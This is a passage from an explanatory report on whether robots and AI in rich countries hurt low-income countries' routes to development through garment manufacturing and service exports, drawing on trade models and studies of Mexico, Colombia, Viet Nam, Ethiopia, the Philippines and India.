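$$\frac{Z_A/L_A}{Z_D/L_D} = \left(\frac{w_A}{w_D}\right)^{\sigma}$$

In this formula, $\sigma$ measures how easily robots replace workers. In the previous section's refrigerator example, it measured how readily customers switched between goods. If wages are ten times higher in the rich economy, it has ten times as many robots per worker when $\sigma$ is 1 and a thousand times as many when $\sigma$ is 3. The economy with more robots gains more when robots improve.

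The model's results depend on $\sigma$. When $\sigma$ is 1, GDP grows by the same percentage in both economies, so the relative gap between them doesn't change. When it is 3, GDP per person in the rich economy eventually rises by about 39 percent, and the poor economy gains much less.

The poor economy may also shrink for a while. Better robots raise the return on investing in robots, and in the buildings and equipment used alongside them, mostly in the rich economy, so savers in the poor economy send their money there. When $\sigma$ is 3, the poor economy's stock of ordinary capital falls for a long time, its GDP dips, and its wages take longer to recover than wages in the rich economy. Later, the poor economy earns enough interest on its foreign assets to consume more than it produces.

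Stopping money from leaving would prevent most of the damage, but also almost all of the long-run gain in consumption. The choice would be harder in practice than in the model, where a single household in each economy earns all the wages and owns all the assets. In a real low-income country, the people with savings abroad would mostly not be the people whose wages had fallen. Many low-income countries also have little industrial investment to lose, so the same pull of money abroad would instead keep new factories from being built.

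When Alonso and colleagues add a second good and divide workers into skilled and unskilled, they find that the poor economy may suffer a permanent loss. Only 2 percent of its workers are skilled, compared with 30 percent in the rich economy, so it specializes in the good that needs less skill. Robots replace unskilled workers, which lowers the price of that good. If $\sigma$ is high enough, the poor economy's GDP ends up lower than it was before robots improved.

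This result depends on which workers the machines replace. Alonso and colleagues mention in a footnote that if robots replaced skilled workers instead, prices would move in the poor economy's favor. That possibility looks more important now than it did in 2020 because AI is much better at cognitive tasks than at physical ones, as Coefficient Giving observes. A shirt could trade for more accounting than before if software did accountants' work, but it would trade for less if a cheap robot did the sewing.

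Across 43 countries in 2010, Alonso and colleagues found that factories had about 1.65 percent more robots per worker where manufacturing wages were 1 percent higher. From this and a similar comparison of changes over time, they suggest that $\sigma$, which measures how easily robots replace workers, may lie between 1.5 and 3. They acknowledge that they have not estimated it rigorously. This range could easily be too high, because high-wage countries may also have more car plants, which use a lot of robots. The poor economy's temporary fall in GDP appears when $\sigma$ is 3, at the top of the range, so it is a less secure prediction than the widening gap.

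Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Global Impact of AI*, using a different and more recent IMF model. The model focuses on how exposed each country's industries are to AI, how prepared the country is to use it, and whether it has access to the necessary data and technology. They find that rich countries gain more, and that better preparation and access in low-income countries would probably not close the gap.

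### When automation brings more orders

Cheaper production in rich countries can also help poor countries. When a rich-country factory automates, its costs fall, so it sells more and needs more parts, some of which come from abroad. Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers (2018) model this possibility in *Robots, Tasks and Trade*, a World Bank working paper.

Suppose an appliance maker buys all its wiring from a poor country, then automates and makes a fifth of the wiring itself. If lower prices raise its sales by 40 percent, its orders from the poor country rise by 12 percent, because $0.8 \times 1.4 = 1.12$. If its sales rise by only 10 percent, the orders fall by 12 percent.

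Artuc and colleagues simulate a fall of more than 90 percent in the cost of using robots. Poor countries sell fewer finished goods in the automated industries but more parts, and benefit from cheaper consumer goods. On balance, their wages and living standards tend to rise. The gains are larger when trade costs are low.

This is a useful correction, but it tells us less about the poorest countries than about middle-income ones. The simulation's "South" consists of Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Turkey and Taiwan, none of which is low-income. Robots in the simulation can do half the tasks in industries such as cars, electronics and machinery, but none in textiles. It therefore can't show what would happen if machines could sew, which is what governments hoping to industrialize by starting with garments most need to know. The simulation also leaves out investment between countries.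 Alonso and colleagues include it but leave out trade in parts, so neither model refutes the other.

Extra orders are most likely to outweigh the losses when machines can do only some stages of production, suppliers in poor countries do the others, shipping is cheap, and customers buy much more as prices fall. The losses are likely to be larger when a machine can make the whole product, or when customers respond to a lower price as they did in the refrigerator example. If robots are also close substitutes for the poor country's workers, the country fares even worse when savings can move easily across borders.

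By these criteria, Mexico has a better chance of gaining than Malawi, because Mexico's factories already supply parts to American manufacturers, while Malawi would probably have to start with finished clothes. Malawi's main protection is that clothes are hard for machines to make. ODI counted garments among the less automated industries in 2018, and as long as that remains true, brands that want cheap shirts still have a reason to hire people.

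## Are robots pulling factories out of low-wage countries?

Robots in the United States have probably reduced Mexico's exports somewhat, but there is little sign that robots have so far pulled factories out of low-wage countries in general. In several datasets, companies and industries with more robots bought more from poorer countries and invested more there. Most of this evidence uses data ending by 2016. It covers industrial robots, mainly programmable arms that weld, paint or move parts, which had little of the AI that might let a machine handle unfamiliar objects. The exporting countries economists have studied most closely, such as Mexico, Colombia and Viet Nam, are richer than any low-income country.

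### Mexico's lost orders

*Robots and Reshoring* (Faber, 2020) compared about 1,800 local labor markets in Mexico between 1990 and 2015. Many Mexican factories assemble American parts and ship the finished goods back. If American companies started doing that assembly at home with robots, the towns that depended on it should have lost jobs relative to other towns.

Faber measured each town's exposure to American robots roughly as

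$$E_c = \sum_i s_{ci}\,\frac{\Delta R_i\,O_i}{L_i}$$

$s_{ci}$ is the share of town $c$'s workers who made exports in industry $i$ in 1990, and $\Delta R_i$ is the number of robots the American industry added. $O_i$ is imports from Mexico as a share of the American industry's output, and $L_i$ is the number of Mexicans making exports in industry $i$.

Suppose American carmakers add 20,000 robots, and imports from Mexico equal 5 percent of the industry's output. The formula counts 5 percent of the robots, or 1,000, as competing with Mexican workers. If 100,000 Mexicans make cars and parts for export, that is ten robots per thousand export workers. A town where a tenth of workers have these jobs has an exposure of one robot per thousand workers.

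At an exposure of one, the share of working-age people with jobs grew by about 0.6 percentage points less over ten years. Average exposure was only 0.3, and Faber puts the national loss at about 270,000 jobs over the whole period. Machine operators with little education lost the most. Exports and the number of export factories fell along with employment, which is consistent with robots replacing Mexican assembly. Robots had no detectable effect before 2000, when they were fewer and less capable.

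American companies might have bought robots in industries that were already declining in Mexico for other reasons. Faber therefore used robot purchases elsewhere in the world to predict American ones, and adjusted for tariff cuts under the North American Free Trade Agreement, Chinese competition and the spread of computers. Faber still found the effect, although the data cannot show whether factories left Mexico or never opened there.

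*Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?* (Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler, 2019) examined Mexican exports from 2004 to 2014. It found that one extra robot per thousand American workers, about twice the actual increase, reduced growth in exports per worker to the United States by 6.7 percent. It found no effect on wage employment in Mexico. *The Future of Work in Latin America and the Caribbean* (Ripani), an Inter-American Development Bank report, found that Mexican employment rose in response to American robots. The evidence that Mexico lost exports is therefore stronger than the evidence for job losses.

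### Colombia and Brazil

*U.S. Robots and their Impacts in the Tropics* (Kugler, Kugler and colleagues, 2020) uses social security records from 2011 to 2016 to test whether Colombians fared worse in industries where American companies had added more robots. It estimates that about 70,000 new American robots eliminated between 63,000 and 100,000 formal jobs in Colombia. The effect was larger in places that had exported more to the United States. Colombia itself had just 124 industrial robots in 2016, so its own automation can't explain much of the loss.

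These numbers look too high. They would put Colombia's yearly losses in the same range as Mexico's, although Mexico sells the United States far more manufactured goods. A later version of the research also found milder effects. Kugler, Kugler and Rodrigo (2025), in *US Robots and their Impacts in Developing Countries*, followed 2.9 million Colombian workers from 2009 to 2016. Workers in highly exposed industries earned 1.4 percent less over the period than workers in industries with little exposure, but they did not work fewer years. They also left their employers less often, whereas the 2020 version had found more dismissals.

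Exports to the United States did fall as American robots spread, but mainly in primary industries such as farming and mining. That is hard to explain if the robots were taking over Colombian factory work. The 2025 version follows people who already had jobs, so it could miss jobs that employers never created. Even so, it gives little support to the earlier estimate of jobs lost.

Stemmler's *Does automation lead to de-industrialization in emerging economies?* (2019) found that foreign robots reduced manufacturing employment in Brazil by reducing its exports of finished goods. They also increased mining employment, because foreign factories bought more materials. Korinek and Stiglitz's model also predicts gains for owners of natural resources. A country that exports ore might therefore benefit from robots abroad even as they make it harder to export manufactured goods such as shirts.

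### Companies that automated and bought more abroad

Spanish companies behaved quite differently from what the Mexican results would suggest. In *Automation, trade and multinational activity*, Stapleton and Webb (2021) used a yearly survey of Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. To separate the effect of robots from the effects of other traits of successful companies, they compared the wording of robot patents with descriptions of workers' tasks. This showed which tasks inventors had recently made it possible to automate, regardless of how well any one Spanish company was doing.

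Companies that adopted robots imported more from lower-income countries and opened more subsidiaries there. Robots made them more productive, and as they grew, they needed more inputs. Companies that adopted robots before relying on imports from lower-income countries became more likely to start importing, and bought more. Those that already relied on such imports when they adopted robots did not change how much they bought, but the share of their imports from lower-income countries fell.

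Stapleton and Webb explain this with the fixed cost of going abroad. Suppose managing a foreign supplier would cost a company $2 million a year, and using the supplier would save it $1 per unit. A company making 1.5 million units keeps the work at home because it would save only $1.5 million. If robots cut its other costs and its sales grow to 2.5 million units, the supplier would save it $2.5 million, which is more than the fixed cost. But if a company already uses a foreign supplier, its robots take over some of the supplier's work, and the extra sales may bring the supplier only enough new work to replace what it lost.

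Artuc and colleagues, whose simulation of cheaper robots appeared in the previous section, also measured trade and found that when rich countries' industries had 10 percent more robots, their imports from less developed countries in the same industry were 6.1 percent higher. Most of the increase was in parts and components. Rich countries' exports to those countries were 11.8 percent higher. If trade in an industry began in balance at $100 million each way, the poorer countries would earn another $6.1 million and spend another $11.8 million. They could gain export jobs in that industry while running a $5.7 million trade deficit in it.

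### Why the studies disagree

The findings differ partly because the robots were installed in different countries. Artuc and colleagues found that robots increased imports from developing countries, but Faber notes that this result disappeared when they looked at the United States alone. American companies had moved a great deal of assembly to Mexico before robots improved. Like the Spanish companies that already had foreign suppliers, they had work abroad that robots could displace.

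Robots abroad also seem to threaten countries that assemble finished goods more than countries that supply the parts and materials. The losses that Stemmler found in Brazil came from exports of finished goods, while exports of materials gained, and most of the extra imports that Artuc and colleagues measured were parts.

The positive results may also overstate the benefit to poor countries as a group. Suppose one Spanish company buys robots, doubles its sales and imports more from Morocco. If it took those sales from a rival that relied even more on Moroccan suppliers, Morocco could lose on balance, even though a comparison of the two companies would show robots and imports rising together. Stapleton and Webb raise this possibility and find that companies without automation bought a larger share of their imports from lower-income countries. Similarly, the Mexican estimates show that exposed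 towns did worse than other towns, but they don't measure how many jobs the country lost.

### What foreign investment shows

de Nicola, Tan and Tang (2026), in *Are Robots Shifting Foreign Direct Investments?*, extend the evidence to 2021. They combine robot counts with records of new foreign projects, such as factories and offices, involving 65 countries. Their main equation shows how one can look for an effect of robots while setting aside many of the other reasons why investors avoid a country:

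$$\log F_{ijkt} = \alpha + \beta \log(1+R_{ik,t-1}) + \theta_{ijt} + \theta_{kt} + \varepsilon_{ijkt}$$

$F$ is investment from country $i$ in country $j$, in industry $k$ and year $t$, and $R$ is the number of robots in that industry in the investing country a year earlier. The term $\theta_{ijt}$ controls for anything that affects all investment from one country in another that year, such as a trade agreement, a war or unreliable electricity. $\theta_{kt}$ controls for anything that affects an industry worldwide, such as a surge in Chinese exports. A tariff on one industry between two particular countries could still distort the result.

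Industries with 1 percent more robots at home invested about 0.1 percent more abroad. When de Nicola and colleagues used robot purchases in countries with similar incomes to estimate the causal effect, the figure rose to 0.84 percent. Because these estimates are so far apart, the direction of the effect is much more believable than its size. About 70 percent of the increase came from a larger number of projects. The number of jobs per project did not change significantly, though job figures in the database are often estimates because investors don't announce them. The effect came mainly from manufacturing projects rather than shops or sales offices, so these companies were still looking for places to manufacture abroad.

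Robot use in the receiving country was not clearly linked to how much investment that country attracted. De Nicola and colleagues conclude that market access, institutions and costs still determine where factories go. That inference is reasonable, but the equation sets those factors aside without measuring them. It would also miss a drop in investment abroad shared by all rich countries. If robots led shoemakers in every rich country to invest less abroad, for example, $\theta_{kt}$ would absorb the decline.

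Robots may do the most harm when a country already looks risky for other reasons. *Global Value Chains in a World of Uncertainty and Automation* (Faber, Kilic and colleagues, 2025) examined how 18 developed countries responded to rising uncertainty in 17 developing ones between 2000 and 2014. In industries where robots could do much of the work, a typical large rise in uncertainty reduced purchases of inputs from developing countries by about 10 percent. In other industries, companies did not shift toward domestic inputs. Robots give buyers a way to get inputs at home when a supplier's country has a coup or an election crisis. Low-income countries are unusually exposed because many are at war or have fragile governments.

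### Why a shirt is harder than a car

This evidence comes mostly from industries that robots handle well. In Stapleton and Webb's survey, makers of vehicles, electronics and plastics automated the most, while makers of clothing and footwear were among the least automated. Poor countries have usually started industrializing with clothing, so the results for cars may be a poor guide to what happens when robots can make clothes.

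Cloth is harder for a robot to handle than a rigid part such as a steel door panel. The panel keeps its shape, so a robot that has located one corner can work out where the others are. Cloth bends, stretches, wrinkles and clings to the layer beneath it, so each touch changes its shape and the robot has to find the edges again before the next stitch. Sewing machines automated stitching long ago, but a person still has to pick up two limp pieces, line them up and guide them through. In 2016, the American inventor Jonathan Zornow got an ordinary industrial robot to sew a T-shirt by first stiffening the fabric with a plastic that dissolves in water, which let the robot handle it almost like sheet metal. But this added steps that a person at a sewing machine doesn't need.

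Manufacturers can also get around the problem by avoiding sewing. Machines can knit an entire sweater in one piece, and they already do most of the work of making a sock. The Argument uses socks to illustrate how completely a market could move once a robot makes something more cheaply, because nobody cares who made their socks. But automation has reduced the number of workers per sock without bringing the whole business back to rich countries. Many of the socks sold there still come from China, Pakistan and Turkey, where workers tend the machines, pack the socks and ship them.

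Adidas's attempt to automate shoemaking was less successful. Faber cites the company's "Speedfactories" in Germany and the United States as an example of companies using robots to bring production home. The factories made 500,000 pairs a year with about 160 workers, compared with more than 1,000 in a typical Asian factory. The experiment was small, since Adidas was selling around 400 million pairs a year at the time. In November 2019, the company announced that it would close both plants and use some of the technology at its suppliers in Asia.

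De Nicola and colleagues report that companies have installed more than 500,000 industrial robots a year for four years running, over twice as many as a decade ago, and that 54 percent of new ones go to China. According to an estimate that Faber cites, installing a robot and fitting it into a production line adds 40 to 150 percent to the purchase price.

Humanoid robots, which have arms and legs and could in principle use equipment designed for people, have become surprisingly cheap. In July 2025, the Chinese company Unitree launched a small one for $5,900. Spread over three years, that is about $2,000 a year, the same as the annual cost of the Malawian worker in Coefficient Giving's example, where the robot cost $50,000. Unitree's robot could not do a garment worker's job, so the comparison doesn't show which is cheaper today, but it suggests that low wages may protect workers less than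 older robot prices imply. The main obstacle is getting robots to handle cloth quickly and reliably. That is partly a software problem, and AI could solve it sooner than the slow decline in robot prices would suggest.

As of late 2026, no major clothing brand appears to have moved its ordinary sewn garments to robots.

### Will richer exporters make room?

Even if people keep sewing shirts, a new exporting country has to win orders from existing exporters. Amirapu and Subramanian (2025) argue that it can if middle-income countries leave some of the markets they now dominate. Manufactured exports that require low or medium skill were worth about $5.3 trillion in 2023, and five producers (China, South Korea, Taiwan, Mexico and Brazil) accounted for about two-thirds of them. Amirapu and Subramanian expect rising wages and hostility toward China to push these producers into more advanced goods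 over the next decade.

They calculate that poorer countries could more than double their exports, to between $2 trillion and $2.5 trillion. That would require capturing half of the markets that the five producers vacate, plus a share of Chinese domestic demand that Amirapu and Subramanian put at $500 billion or more. This would create 50 to 60 million jobs, even if labor-saving technology means exports now employ half as many people as they once did.

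If poorer countries now export about $1 trillion, the five producers would have to give up between 30 and 55 percent of their sales in ten years. The poorer countries would gain between $1 trillion and $1.5 trillion, of which $500 billion would come from sales to China. The other $500 billion to $1 trillion must come from markets the five vacate. Since poorer countries capture only half of what is vacated, the five would have to give up between $1 trillion and $2 trillion of the roughly $3.5 trillion they sell today.

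China's record in clothing suggests that the lower figure is possible but the higher one is doubtful. According to World Trade Organization figures, China's share of world clothing exports has fallen from just under 40 percent in the early 2010s to about 30 percent, a loss of a quarter of its share in roughly a decade. Low wages matter more in clothing than in most industries, and the five producers would need to lose share at least that fast across a much wider range of goods.

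Robots could also let China keep factories that would otherwise move to poorer countries. When wages rise at a Chinese factory, its owner can move to Ethiopia or automate and stay near existing suppliers and a good port. China's large share of new robots suggests that many owners are automating. The studies of American and Spanish robots can't detect this loss to poorer countries, because a factory that stays in China doesn't show up as one that returned to America or Spain. Amirapu and Subramanian want poor countries to "nudge" middle-income ones to make room for them, but countries like Malawi have little to offer China in return.

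Most of the gain would probably go to countries outside the low-income group. Amirapu and Subramanian have South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa in mind, and the 25 poorest countries export far less than $1 trillion. India and Bangladesh already have the factories and would benefit first. But even a small share of the market can matter a great deal to a small country. World clothing exports are worth somewhat more than $500 billion a year, so 1 percent of them would be several times Malawi's total exports.

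Low-income countries could look for customers outside the United States and Europe. Since December 2024, China has charged no tariffs on goods from most of the world's least developed countries, a United Nations category that includes nearly all low-income countries. African countries could also sell more to one another. A shirt made in Ethiopia for sale in Kenya doesn't have to compete with shirts from automated factories in the United States, but it does have to compete with Chinese shirts, including those made with the help of robots. Regional buyers are poorer, so they provide a smaller market and perhaps less pressure to improve quality than the foreign buyers who taught Egyptian rug makers to weave better.

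### Ethiopia's industrial parks

Ethiopia tried harder than almost any other low-income country to follow the Asian route. Its best-known industrial park, at Hawassa, opened in 2016 after about nine months of construction. The government provided finished factory buildings, cheap hydroelectric power and tax breaks. Basic pay was around $26 a month, a fraction of what garment workers earned in China. PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, built a factory there and brought some of its suppliers. Goods from the park entered the United States duty-free under the African Growth and Opportunity Act.

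Many workers in Ethiopia's factories came from the countryside, found that wages of $26 a month barely covered rent and food, and soon quit. Factories kept training beginners, who produced less than experienced workers, so labor costs per shirt were not as low as the wage gap with other countries implied.

Then civil war broke out in the northern region of Tigray in November 2020. A year later, PVH announced that it would close its factory, and in January 2022, the United States ended Ethiopia's duty-free access over human rights abuses in the war. The ordinary American duty on a cotton T-shirt is 16.5 percent, or about $0.50 on a shirt valued at $3. That is more than the $0.30 of wages in the earlier example of a productive factory in a poor country, so even paying workers nothing would not have offset the duty.

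Robots played no evident part in this. Orders that left Ethiopia presumably went to other low-wage countries, since buyers had no robots that could sew the same garments. If buyers had had such robots, peace and a new trade deal might not have been enough to bring those orders back.

### Viet Nam's success with robots

Viet Nam shows that a low-wage exporter can gain from installing robots itself, although not all of its workers benefit. *Industrial Automation and Jobs in an Emerging Economy* (Arias, César and colleagues, 2026) compared Vietnamese districts between 2014 and 2020, when robots were spreading quickly. It used worldwide trends in each industry to predict where robots would arrive. One additional robot per thousand workers increased a district's employment by 6 to 9 percent and average hourly wages by 2 to 4 percent.

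These large effects are differences between districts, and some of the extra workers had moved in from elsewhere. The share of people with jobs stayed the same, because population grew along with employment. Exports, imports and productivity also grew faster in districts with more robots. Lower costs let factories sell much more on the world market, and nearby service and construction businesses hired people too.

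The gains went mainly to workers with medium or high skills. Low-skilled workers in routine jobs lost formal employment and either took informal work or moved away. Wig and garment factories had once hired people like them straight from the farm. Viet Nam could absorb some of these job losses because other parts of its economy were growing, but if a country's first factories are highly automated, they might hire few low-skilled workers to begin with.

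Viet Nam also had many advantages besides cheap labor. Trade agreements cut tariffs on its manufactured goods from 16.6 to 1.1 percent, and trade reached 184 percent of GDP in 2022. Companies that wanted an alternative to China moved there even before American tariffs on Chinese goods gave them another reason. Foreign-owned companies and exporters then led the adoption of robots. Viet Nam used the years when labor was its main attraction to move into goods that depend less on labor, and electronics and machinery now make up nearly half of its exports.

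### How long could the route stay open?

A low-income country could still attract labor-intensive factories if it meets several conditions at once. It must make products that machines handle badly, which for now include most sewn clothing. Its labor cost per shirt must be low, and its power supply and port must be reliable enough to deliver orders on time. It also needs tariff-free access to more than one large market, so that a single US trade decision can't close its factories. Above all, it needs peace. Few of the 25 low-income countries meet these conditions today, but those that do could gain quite a lot from a small share of the market.

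Mayer (2024), in *Robots and industrialization*, expects labor-intensive industry to remain open to newcomers until robots become cheap enough for lower-wage industries, and eventually for lower-income countries. He thinks robots are already making it harder to move on to better-paid manufacturing. A country that stays in garments gains much less than one that moves on, as Korea did. Mayer suggests using industrial policy to build links between local industries, which could also make buyers less inclined to take production home. For example, an Ethiopian garment factory that buys Ethiopian cloth and zippers would lose those suppliers if it moved.

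Nobody can reliably say when the opportunity will end. ODI estimated in 2018 that African countries had about a decade, and progress in AI gives little reason to extend that. Sewing machines are cheap and easy to resell, so a garment factory can make sense even if its owner expects only five good years. A government that builds roads, power lines and an industrial park is committing its money for much longer. It would be safer building things that other businesses can use if the garment orders stop, and treating any export factories as a source of income and training for perhaps ten years.

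## Can exporting services replace exporting goods?

A country can sell bookkeeping or customer support to foreign companies without needing a port or paying for freight. India and the Philippines have built large industries this way that earn a great deal of foreign currency. But service exporters have never employed nearly as large a share of workers as factories once did, and they hire people with much more schooling. AI is also much better at office work than robots are at sewing, so a low-income country that starts with call centers may have less time before automation replaces its workers than one that starts with garments.

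### What India and the Philippines achieved

Business process outsourcing (BPO) is call-center, back-office and similar work done in one country for firms in another. It is one type of digitally delivered service, as are software and consulting sold over computer networks. Bjurman Bergman and Wang (2025), in *Co-worker, Coach, or Competitor?*, report that world exports of digitally delivered services reached $4.25 trillion in 2023, four times their 2005 level. India had 6 percent of the market, or about $255 billion. The Philippines' exports grew from $4.2 billion in 2005 to $29.4 billion in 2023, and its call centers employ roughly 40 percent of the world's outsourced customer service workers.

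These industries pass the first of the three tests, export income, and may do better than the headline figures show. A garment factory usually has to import cloth before it can export shirts, while a call center spends mostly on local staff, so more of each dollar it earns stays in the country.

Service exports create relatively few jobs. The Philippine outsourcing industry employs about 1.82 million people, or 3.7 percent of the country's workers, after two decades of rapid growth. India's IT and outsourcing companies employ more than 5 million people, which is under 1 percent of Indian workers. By comparison, in Rodrik's data, factories still employed nearly 19 percent of workers at their peak after 1990.

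Service exporters also hire different people than factories do. Indian software companies recruit mainly engineering graduates. Philippine call centers often take people who finished secondary school or left college early, but applicants need English fluent enough to calm angry customers. The women who left Korean farms for wig factories could not have done this work. Even so, women hold about 54 percent of the jobs in Philippine outsourcing and 34 percent in Indian IT.

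The evidence on learning is thinner. Some Indian firms evidently learned a lot, since Tata Consultancy Services and Infosys began with low-cost programming and now compete with Western consultancies for large contracts. For the Philippines, Bjurman Bergman and Wang point out that foreign-owned service firms use three times as much data and software per worker as local firms with equally fast internet. That shows that foreign firms brought better technology with them, but not that local firms learned to use it. Nothing in this literature is as convincing as the experiment with Egyptian rug makers.

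### The argument for services and the main objection

The economists Richard Baldwin and Rikard Forslid made the best-known case for development through service exports in *Globotics and Development* (2020). They argue that robots are reducing the number of factory jobs, while video calls, online platforms and machine translation let people sell services remotely. Poor countries can therefore export their cheap labor directly instead of using it to make goods for export. Baldwin and Forslid expect the next fast-growing countries to follow India's service-led path more than China's manufacturing-led one.

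Generative AI could strengthen the case for exporting services. *The Unexpected Consequences of GenAI for Globalization*, from the Japanese government research institute RIETI, describes the technology as an assistant that helps less skilled workers most and lowers language barriers. A bookkeeper in Madagascar who speaks French and Malagasy could use it to write to clients in Texas.

One objection to relying on service exports is that work which is easy to send abroad is usually easy to automate too. Before a bank can hand its customer calls to a company in Manila, it has to write down the procedures, digitize the records and decide how to measure a good call. A software developer needs the same things to automate the work. IESE Insight's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* raises the possibility that companies will reverse decades of sending routine office work to poorer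 countries, depending on how AI develops.

Low wages also offer less protection in services than in manufacturing, because the price of AI can fall so fast. *Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) cites a Stanford estimate that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (word fragments) between November 2022 and October 2024, or about 95 percent a year. The earlier example of automated manufacturing assumed a fall of 15 percent a year.

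Suppose automating a task costs ten times as much as paying a worker to do it. If the cost of automation falls 15 percent a year, the worker stays cheaper for 14 years, and halving the wage adds about four more. If it falls 95 percent a year, the worker stays cheaper for about nine months, and halving the wage adds less than three. Actual costs fall more slowly than that, because companies tend to move to better models that do more computing per task, and must also pay people to install the software and check its work. But a country can't count on low wages to keep this work if the cost of automation falls at anything like 95 percent a year.

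### Hiring since ChatGPT

The broadest evidence of how AI has affected hiring so far comes from a study by Huang and colleagues of 555 million online job postings in 84 countries from early 2021 to mid-2025. *Who Takes the Hit?* (2026), a seminar summary from AMRO, an East Asian economic research office, reports the results. The study compared occupations in which AI could more easily replace workers with other occupations, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In high-income countries, postings for the more replaceable occupations fell by 5.8 percent relative to the others, and the gap widened over time. In middle- and low-income countries, the effect was much smaller and statistically insignificant.

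That average is less reassuring for service exporters than it looks, because most poorer countries export few digital services. Among countries with similar incomes, Huang and colleagues found larger losses where people used more AI, had more schooling and spoke better English, and where the economy specialized more in digital services trade. A country needs most of those things to build a call-center industry.

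South Asian data fit this pattern. The World Bank (2025) found that listings there for the jobs most exposed to AI and easiest to replace with it fell by around 20 percent relative to other occupations. Moderately educated young workers were especially vulnerable, particularly in business services and IT.

*AI's Economic Impact* (2026), a chapter of the World Bank's World Development Report, looks at about 196,000 South Asian firms. Firms with fairly high exposure to AI cut their job postings by 1.6 percent relative to firms with fairly low exposure. This is much smaller than 20 percent because it averages over all of a firm's jobs, most of which AI can't easily replace. Firms with international connections slowed their hiring more than purely local ones did. The World Bank suggests this is because multinationals can easily shift an automated task from one country to another, and because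 local firms have adopted AI more slowly.

The largest losses appear among freelancers. Betai and Chen (2026), in *Automation without Borders*, studied a large online marketplace where companies hire people for short projects, 91 percent of them across borders. They had an AI model score more than 2,700 skills by how well AI could perform them, then compared contracts before and after ChatGPT's release. For a skill with average exposure to AI, contracts going to developing countries fell by 34 percent. Workers who stayed on the platform got 37 percent fewer jobs, but the average job paid 41 percent more, so their total earnings didn't change significantly. The number of active workers fell by about a third, and the top 1 percent took a much larger share of the work.

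The 34 percent is measured against a hypothetical skill that AI can't perform at all, so it probably shouldn't be read as the platform's total loss. Freelance projects are also unusually easy to cancel. A company that wants a product description translated can try a chatbot that afternoon, but a bank with a five-year call-center contract can't switch that quickly.

Trade data are less worrying so far. According to the World Bank, Bastos and Nayyar's study of US services trade found no measurable effect of AI on the offshoring of services, and an earlier study by Stapleton and O'Kane found that AI increased offshoring by making companies more productive. Overall, there is fairly good evidence that AI has reduced demand for people who do routine digital work, but only weak evidence that it has reduced any poor country's total service exports.

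### Growing companies that hire fewer beginners

An industry's total exports and employment can both rise while it becomes much harder to get a first job in it. A company's hiring has to cover the people who leave as well as any growth:

$$\text{new hires} = \text{people who leave} + \text{growth in headcount}$$

If a company with 100,000 employees loses 20,000 in a year and grows by 2,000, it hires 22,000 people. If only 12,000 leave the next year and it again grows by 2,000, it hires 14,000. The company grows by the same number in both years, but applicants in the second year find 36 percent fewer openings.

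Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT company, hired about 42,000 new graduates in the financial year ending in March 2025, down from around 100,000 in the year ending in March 2022. Its total workforce grew from about 592,000 to 608,000 between those dates. AI can't explain most of the drop in graduate hiring, because the first year was a pandemic boom in which staff were also quitting in large numbers. More experienced staff are also at risk. In July 2025, the company announced that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, mostly at middle and senior levels.

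Exports can also grow while workers lose jobs. Ohnsorge (2026), in *Jobs, AI, and Trade*, reports that South Asia's outsourcing industry adopted AI rapidly, and that its exports surged while younger workers with upper-middle skill levels lost jobs. This timing doesn't prove that AI caused either the export growth or the job losses. Still, a finance ministry that looked only at foreign-currency earnings would have missed the job losses.

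Bjurman Bergman and Wang interviewed 40 exporting firms in the Philippines and Uzbekistan and heard that job losses were still modest but fell mainly on junior and lower-skilled staff. Managers have some reason to play down losses to outsiders, so the actual losses may be larger. Losing junior jobs could also leave firms short of senior staff later, because most of today's call-center supervisors and software architects started in those jobs.

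### An assistant for inexperienced workers

The best evidence that AI can help workers in this industry comes from *Generative AI at Work*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. They followed about 5,000 customer-support agents, most of them outside the United States and many in the Philippines, while a large software company gradually introduced an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies during text chats, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Because agents got it at different times, the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting.

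With the assistant, agents resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour. The least experienced gained roughly 30 percent, while the most experienced gained very little. The developers had trained the assistant on past conversations, including those of the best agents, so beginners could learn those agents' habits from it. Agents with two months of experience who used the assistant did about as well as agents with six months who didn't.

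This is encouraging for a country whose workers are all new to the job. The effect on the number of jobs depends on demand. If each agent handles 15 percent more chats, a client needs 13 percent fewer agents for the same number of customers, so employment rises only if the industry's workload grows by more than 15 percent. The Philippines already has so much of the world market that it would struggle to grow that much without lowering prices. A small newcomer could do so by taking a few contracts from firms in Manila, though agents there can use the same assistant.

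The study also describes an early tool that could only make suggestions, which the company introduced mostly in 2020 and 2021. AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks, can now handle many support conversations from start to finish. The results show how much a person gains when a company keeps them in the conversation, but not how many companies will do so.

Bjurman Bergman and Wang expect some clients to keep outsourcing but demand a much lower price once they know that AI is doing the work. An outsourcing company that can build its own AI tools might do well from such contracts, but one that only supplies staff would probably lose them.

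### When local firms buy foreign AI

Service firms that sell only at home will also use AI, usually bought from a foreign supplier. The country then has to earn the foreign currency to pay for it. In "Burning the Bridge", Levy Yeyati uses a model to work out when this leaves the country poorer.

The model has three parts. Tradable industries sell at a world price. Local services, such as accounting for local shops, can replace workers with foreign AI agents. A third group of activities, such as personal care, can only use people. Residents spend a share $\gamma_T$ of their income on tradables and $\gamma_N$ on the local services that can use agents. Payments to foreign AI suppliers take a share $\mu_T$ of revenue in tradables and $\mu_N$ in local services. If the country doesn't borrow, its tradable output $Y_T$ has to cover both what residents buy and what the country owes for agents, which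 gives total income

$$E = \frac{(1-\mu_T)\,Y_T}{\gamma_T + \gamma_N\,\mu_N}$$

In Brazil, $\gamma_T$ is 0.364 and $\gamma_N$ is 0.354. Suppose tradable output is 364 and nobody uses agents yet, so income is $364/0.364 = 1{,}000$. Agents then start doing a fifth of the tasks in local services, and firms there spend about 10 percent of their revenue on them. Income falls to $364/(0.364 + 0.0354)$, or about 911. The country now spends on agents part of what it used to spend on its own tradable goods, and local firms sell less because their customers have less income. Tradable output would have to grow by almost 10 percent to bring income back to 1,000.

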